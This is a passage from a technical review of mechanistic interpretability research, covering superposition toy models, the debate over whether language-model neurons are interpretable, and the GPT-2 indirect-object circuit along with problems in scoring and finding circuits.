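The better choice also depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, sharing the dimension without a bias gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip/3. When the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only if p is below about 0.18.

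Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of feature importance and sparsity, and plotted what happened to the second feature. The phase diagram has three regions. In one, the network does not represent the second feature; in another, it stores both features in superposition; and in the third, it uses its single dimension for the second feature alone. The boundaries are sharp because the network has only a few sensible solutions, and the best one changes where their losses cross.

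More complicated arrangements appeared with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To describe them, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature with a dimension of its own scores 1, and two features in opposite directions score 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. As the features became sparser, their scores clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a geometric figure:

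| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tetrahedron** | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| **Triangle** | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| **Opposite pair** | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Pentagon** | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| **Square antiprism** | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these figures also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere would spread out. The problems are similar because features interfere less when their directions are further apart. Unequal features distort the figures. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four shifted towards it. Once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the fifth feature. They thought the geometry was probably at least partly specific to their toy model, but were more confident that superposition itself occurs in real networks.

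### What the toy model leaves out

The features in the basic model are sparse and independent, the network only has to reproduce its input, and the hidden layer stores information without computing anything. Because the hidden layer has no activation function, rotating its coordinates need not change the output, so it has no neurons in the usual sense. It resembles a transformer's residual stream more than an MLP layer, even though researchers wanted to explain polysemantic neurons.

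Real features are often correlated. In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to put features at right angles if they occur together. If there isn't room, the network places them side by side, and with still less room it merges them into one direction that represents their sum. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference between correlated features can help, because each feature is evidence for the other. A few directions account for most of the variation in the paper's text data, so treating interference as random noise may be a poor approximation for language models.

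The toy model also represents a feature as a direction, with the length of the vector giving the feature's strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steers the model towards a different task at each of four lengths. If length meant only strength, changing it would only change how strongly the vector steers towards one task. Hewitt trained the vector to have this effect, so the result doesn't show how often models use directions this way in normal operation.

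### Computing in superposition

A layer that only stores features is of limited use, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. As in the pizza networks, computing an absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons, so 40 neurons can do this for 20 features. They gave a 40-neuron network 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network mixed several in each neuron and still computed useful approximations.

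One trick used unequal weights. For example, a neuron could compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), then add half of the result to the first output and twice the result to the second. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1, the second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives an error of only 0.25. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives an error of 4. Another neuron then makes the second output's total negative, and the final ReLU sets it to 0.

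Theorists have since studied the limits of such methods. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes, for each pair of m sparse features, whether both are present. It needs about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100, while the number of pairs is 499,500.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, whereas representing them can take as few as log m′. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 4,000 neurons compared with 20 or fewer. For these problems, a layer can therefore represent far more features than it can compute.

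These constructions show what is possible, but it has been harder to show that training finds them. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the network's advantage to a design accident that mixed other inputs into the target answers. Without this mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest.

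*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a version of the same network to minimise the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. This penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, so ignoring half of the functions results in a high loss. In the trained network, each feature had its own small set of neurons, and these sets overlapped. The paper argues that this is genuine computation in superposition. It also states that until very recently no toy model had acquired this ability through training, so it evidently doesn't count the absolute-value network as an example.

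### A prediction about larger models

The toy model also makes a prediction that researchers can compare with real language models. As language models grow, their loss falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether superposition could explain this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained versions of the toy model in which some features were much more common than others, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition.

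With little superposition, a network stores the most common features and leaves out the rest. Its loss depends on how often the omitted features occur, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. With strong superposition, the network stores all the features, and its loss comes from interference between them. When many directions share m dimensions as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m, so doubling the width m should halve this loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

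Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, which have about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its row in the final matrix as its direction. The squared overlaps between directions fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that width can't remove, the remaining loss fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models implied a power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

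The overlaps are weak evidence because random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. A model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions must have some overlap, however it was trained. The exponent is a better test, but wider models are usually deeper too, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. Their prediction concerns the width of the residual stream, so it could be right even if MLP neurons contain no superposition.

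### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, an analyst has to find the features' directions before studying circuits. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c), then reconstructs x from that list. Researchers train it to reconstruct x accurately while keeping most entries of f at zero, hoping that each entry will correspond to one feature.

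*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers and found extra detectors that filled gaps in the known families. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

However, an autoencoder's features may not be the network's own. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with known features and found that an autoencoder mixes correlated features together when it is allowed too few active entries, even if the features' true directions are at right angles. Autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. If neurons turn out to be understandable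 directly, researchers can avoid these errors.

### Cammarata's challenge

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had co-written *Zoom In* with Olah and others. That paper introduced superposition through a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover.

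According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, but superposition is useful only if something can separate the features again, as the matrix Wᵀ and the ReLU do in the toy model. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The larger claim is that architecture caused most of the difficulty in interpreting neurons. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In this version, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

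Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly interpretable. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, whereas in the toy model a shortage of dimensions makes unrelated sparse features share them. For example, one neuron might respond to cars in general, while a larger network has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to what it first detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detected were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, followed its least legible neurons, and found that they too had come to detect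 related things.

These experiments are strong evidence that the messy neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were not an unavoidable result of having too many features. They are weaker evidence against the toy model, which also has regimes without superposition. The toy model's correlated features merge when there isn't enough space to represent them separately, much as different kinds of car do in Cammarata's small networks. Architecture also doesn't obviously explain the curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found, because those were in early layers and Cammarata blames the architecture for problems in later ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, were a worse basis for explanation than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, but AlexNet may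 have its own architectural problems.

### The neurons of language models

Language models are a harder case because they learn a great many rare facts, and the toy model favours superposition when features are rare. Earlier audits were discouraging. Cammarata cites one from 2023 in which the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Another study that year, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, also from 2023, reported clear examples of both single-feature neurons and superposition.

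In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Because the tools have improved along with the models, the contrast with 2023 doesn't show how much the networks have changed.

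Goodfire's companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured more. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, known as experts. Tigges and colleagues tested three things:

- **Sparsity.** They ablated the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.
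- **Number of roles.** For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "Tornado".
- **Predictability.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron, in the range where it fires strongly.

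The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This test is impressive because a description has to work on text that nobody used to produce it. The 95% figure is less impressive, since even a vague description such as "American geography" would separate most passages about Colorado from random text. Separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

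Two other groups found further support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". Around 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with the sparse-autoencoder circuits.

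Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the token "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to that fact.

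In practical tests reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Replies to Goodfire

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Every one of these neurons could have a single clear meaning, and an explanation of one prediction would still be enormous.

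inneratom-ai also questions the figures for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on the identity of the token.

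Average loss is also a poor measure for this dispute. The features that the toy model puts in superposition are rare, so ablating the neurons that represent them might barely change the average while destroying the model's accuracy on obscure subjects. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) similarly argues that test text should include gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt, because interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly.

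Arora and colleagues traced neuron circuits for fairly simple tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, which has a simple rule and two possible answers. In another, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For that task, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons. Even when a single neuron is easy to describe, the description may not explain how thousands of neurons produce a long chain of reasoning.

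In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes a compromise in which the residual stream uses something like superposition and the MLP neurons do not. She argues that compression is more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. She also cites a parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts. It yielded fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

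This compromise fits much of the evidence. The toy model's hidden layer and the part of language models that Liu and colleagues tested both resemble the residual stream, while Goodfire's results concern MLP neurons. If Linsefors is right, the toy model describes how transformers store information but doesn't explain the polysemantic neurons that motivated it.

### Evidence that would settle it

The toy model predicts that two unrelated features sharing a dimension in opposite directions will interfere, each weakening the other when both are active. Ordinary text rarely contains such pairs, so researchers would have to find features that share neurons or directions, write prompts that contain both, and compare the errors with those on prompts where the features don't occur together. Errors of the predicted size would be strong evidence for superposition. Their absence would suggest that the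 overlap is harmless or that the supposed features are not the ones the model uses.

Another test would look for the circuit that Cammarata says is missing. The circuit would need to have a feature spread over neurons that also have other functions, and a later component that recovers the feature by combining those neurons. Patching the combination should change the model's behaviour in a way that patching any single neuron doesn't.

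Training the same network several times might also help distinguish the two explanations. Arbitrary packing should group different features together each time, while the groupings should be more consistent if neurons come to respond to related features. But correlations can also make superposition repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small networks in each of several settings and compared how they arranged features. The average correlation between runs was about 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, and between 0.80 and 0.92 when correlations linked all the inputs. Repeated groupings would therefore count against superposition only if the grouped features rarely occur together in the training data.

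The most direct test would repeat Cammarata's size experiment on language models, using the same training text and raters who don't know which model a neuron came from. The result would favour Cammarata if neurons in smaller models cover broader concepts, and superposition if they combine more unrelated ones. The raters would have to include weak activations, because many neurons in the absolute-value network had one main feature and several others with smaller weights, and such neurons can seem to represent only that feature when raters examine just their strongest activations.

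Automatic measures can't yet replace the raters. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the amount of superposition from a sparse autoencoder's output and checks the method on toy networks with known features. An autoencoder that splits or merges a language model's true features would distort the estimate, and nobody has the list of those features needed to detect the error.

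## The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Researchers can study circuits without settling whether neurons are the right units by treating whole attention heads as the parts. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each.

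Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

A simple rule solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that a circuit of 26 heads follows this rule.

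### Tracing the circuit backwards

The researchers worked backward from the output using path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes everything a head affects, whereas path patching changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same template but three different names, so the grammar was the same but there was no right answer. If patching a route lowers the logit difference, that route carries information about which name to choose.

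The first search found three heads that directly raise the logit of the right name. At the end of the sentence, these heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a name. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

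Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) make the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John" by changing the name movers' queries. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass on both the name to avoid and the position to avoid. The position has the larger effect.

The position comes from earlier heads. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", using the two-layer mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described. In this circuit, their output points to a position rather than predicting the next token.

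| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous-token, induction and duplicate-token** | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| **S-inhibition** | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| **Name mover** | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| **Negative name mover** | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| **Backup name mover** | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

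The circuit omits the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Ablating any one MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads move information about names, but not what the MLPs contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the heads in circuit C work normally and every other head outputs its average over the three-name sentences. Averages over the original sentences would still contain the information that some name occurs twice, which helps determine the answer. M is the whole model, and C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K.

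- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's 3.56.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.
- **Minimality** requires every head to matter. For each head, there must be some set K such that removing the head as well as K noticeably changes the circuit's score.

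Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. One of them alone is faithful, but it fails the completeness test because ablating its heads leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model still works using the other one. A circuit that includes both halves passes the completeness test. Each half also passes the minimality test, because it becomes essential once the other is removed.

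All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, the circuit and the model responded similarly. But when they chose heads to remove one at a time to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed several types of head, and nobody has explained them.

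A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Comparing the circuits on faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the less complete one. Removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete, although the targeted search found equally bad sets in both circuits.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. The researchers suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to such losses.

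Such compensation, called self-repair, is common. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its output directly adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. On ordinary text, self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

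Some of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A head with a large direct effect usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. Normalisation then scales up everything that remains, including the other evidence for the correct token. Analysts who treat normalisation as a constant factor miss this effect. Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components wrote, and cancel less when a head writes less. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

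Because of self-repair, an automated search that discards whatever has a small effect may discard heads that the intact model uses.

### How the score depends on the test

The figure of 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of edges but ablated whole heads. Ablating edges instead raised the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit separated the names more strongly than the full model does. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from a single other prompt instead of averages, or ablated heads at every token position. Scores were higher for sentences that name the subject first.

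The circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Results varied so much between prompts that the circuit often matched the model poorly on individual prompts even when the average was good.

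Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer, so that researchers know the correct circuit. In one such model, a certain edge carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge seems unnecessary when researchers swap in activations from another prompt, but it seems essential when they set its activations to zero, which destroys the information. Three search methods that had appeared to make mistakes recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search.

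The choice of ablation method has a similar effect on the indirect-object task. Mean ablation preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the resulting circuit explains which name the model picks. A researcher who also wants to know why the model outputs a name at all should use zero ablation. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

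### Prompts that break the rule

If the model discards repeated names, it should struggle when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. It was 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This confirmed a prediction of the circuit, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit. But discarding repeated names gives no answer when both names are repeated, and the model was still right 77% of the time.

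In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on similar prompts and compared its logit difference with the model's.

| Mentions of the right name | Model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| **Two** | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| **Three** | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

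The circuit did better than the model because of the ablation. In the original sentences, the second "John" was the only token whose route through the duplicate-detecting heads mattered, so the circuit includes no other route. Ablating everything outside the circuit removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", which happens to be right, whereas in the full model one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names.

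Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits used all the original heads and added routes from the extra tokens. Their edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for two mentions and 85% for three. The heads evidently do the same job in a wider range of sentences, but the original circuit's boundary was specific to the templates.

The choice of prompts can also merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found in Llama 3.1 8B on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, while a circuit found on either task alone was not. A circuit's high score on a set of prompts is therefore no evidence that the model handles them all the same way.

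### Counting the explanations that pass

Besides one circuit getting different scores, many different circuits can get the same perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this second problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers, and learned logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1.

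They began by listing every subgraph of a network, running each one on its own, and keeping those that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.25 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only values above 0.75. Later neurons rule out some interpretations but usually not all.

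They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a logical formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested each match by copying the neurons' activations from one input to another. The match held only if this changed the network's output exactly as copying the corresponding value changed the formula's output.

In one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, 85 circuits made no errors. Each had about 536 interpretations on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations. Méloux and colleagues also started from formulas and looked for neurons that matched them. They tried only two formulas and found 159 ways to match them to neurons, with perfect matches for both.

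As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. These counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation.

One logic gate is an easy test to pass because it has only four possible inputs. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Larger networks with richer inputs can also have many valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

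### Several circuits in GPT-2 itself

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Two of the resulting circuits, A and B, had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the total. Each circuit chose the right name every time when all edges outside it were set to zero, yet the two shared only 96 edges, about as many as expected by chance. They found 20 good circuits in all. One had just three edges, and for each of those edges they found another good circuit without it.

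They argue that the model supports the task in several ways during normal operation, and that these are not backups like those of Wang and colleagues, which become active only after an ablation. Their own figures leave some doubt about this. Ablating A leaves 93% of B's edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, so B's remaining edges can't do the task while the rest of the model is running. Either the few shared edges are crucial, or B works only when the rest of the model is ablated. Accuracy is also a lenient measure, because the right name only has to score higher than the other one. A three-edge circuit can do that without matching the model's logits.

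Repeated searches can produce different circuits even without a penalty for overlap, as in the copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues. They compare this to what biologists call degeneracy. In their explanation, many edges can be removed individually because information can take another route, but the search has to keep some of them, and small differences in the prompts determine which. They recommend running a search several times and keeping only the edges that most runs select.

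Méloux and colleagues discuss whether having several valid explanations is a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model's behaviour. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. The interchangeable circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues seem harmless by this standard.

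The argument works only if the explanations agree on the cases that matter to the user. Someone who wanted to remove GPT-2's ability to identify indirect objects might ablate the three name movers and find the ability almost intact. Two circuits that agree on the original templates could also disagree when a name is repeated. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because Méloux and colleagues found that they could not single out one candidate by its simplicity, even in their small networks. They suggest stricter tests that also require researchers to justify leaving out the rest of the network.

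### Why the best circuit is hard to find

Exhaustive search is infeasible in a real model. Even GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any more efficient method could always succeed. They analysed MLPs at the level of neurons and classified each search problem by how quickly the computation it requires grows with the network's size.

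| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find a circuit for one input and one neuron that it cannot lose | Efficient |
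| Find neurons that fire for one set of inputs and not for another | Efficient |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. When a circuit has to work on every input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the problem stays hard when the network's depth is limited, and that it is hard to find a circuit even close to the smallest possible size.

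The fourth problem in the table is easy because the whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not. If we remove neurons one by one, the output must change at some point. The neuron whose removal changes it was necessary to the circuit that remained just before, though other neurons in that circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which also removes components one at a time, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why ACDC produces useful circuits that contain unnecessary parts and often fail on new inputs.

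These results describe the networks of a given size that are hardest to analyze, and trained networks may be easier. For instance, if a network has many valid circuits, a search is more likely to find one, though that is also a reason not to treat that circuit as the only mechanism. Researchers can translate the single-input problems into satisfiability, a standard logic problem with good practical solvers. They can also limit the part that needs the most computation to a small set of neurons. For example, checking whether a network keeps working when any few neurons from a chosen group are removed is feasible if the group is small, even when the network is large. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that worst-case hardness "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, but they think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not easy in general.

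### When the worse circuit scores higher

A better search method helps only if better circuits get higher scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's on 100 prompts. Then they measured performance on 100 new prompts, usually as the share of answers that matched the intact model's. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

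Four automated search methods, including ACDC, produced circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models. Depending on the method, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs when both measurements replaced outside signals with activations from other prompts. When Geng and colleagues used zeros instead to calculate faithfulness, it misranked 37.6% to 44.1%. They also made variants of the indirect-object circuit by swapping some of its edges for others. Faithfulness misranked 6.1% of those pairs with activations from other prompts, 24.7% with averages and 19.5% with zeros.

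Many of the errors were small. With activations from other prompts, the misranked circuits from the search methods were worse by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average. Closeness of probabilities and agreement on answers are different measures, so they will sometimes give different rankings. Zero ablation caused much larger losses. On a task where the model completes a range of years with a later year, the edited circuits that faithfulness wrongly ranked higher scored about 25 points lower on average.

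Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. The heads in a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and ablation replaces those inputs with unfamiliar ones. One circuit may perform better than another with these replacements without being closer to how the model normally works. To test this explanation, they restored some of the original outside inputs for 100 misranked pairs of circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the experiment shows that context can cause misranking but gives no general rule for which signals to restore.

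### Certified circuits

Changing a few prompts can change which circuit a search finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a method that limits this instability. The method runs an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts and counts how often each edge appears. The final circuit contains only the edges that appear in more than a fixed share, τ, of the runs.

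The guarantee comes from the random deletions. Suppose each run drops every prompt with probability p, and someone changes r prompts. With probability pʳ, a run drops all the changed prompts and gives the same result as before. The change can therefore alter an edge's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that started above τ keeps a majority as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, which gives the largest permitted number of changes:

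r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Dropping 99% of the prompts in each run raises r to 59, but the search must then start with a large set of prompts. Because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs, Anani and colleagues state the guarantee with 99.9% confidence.

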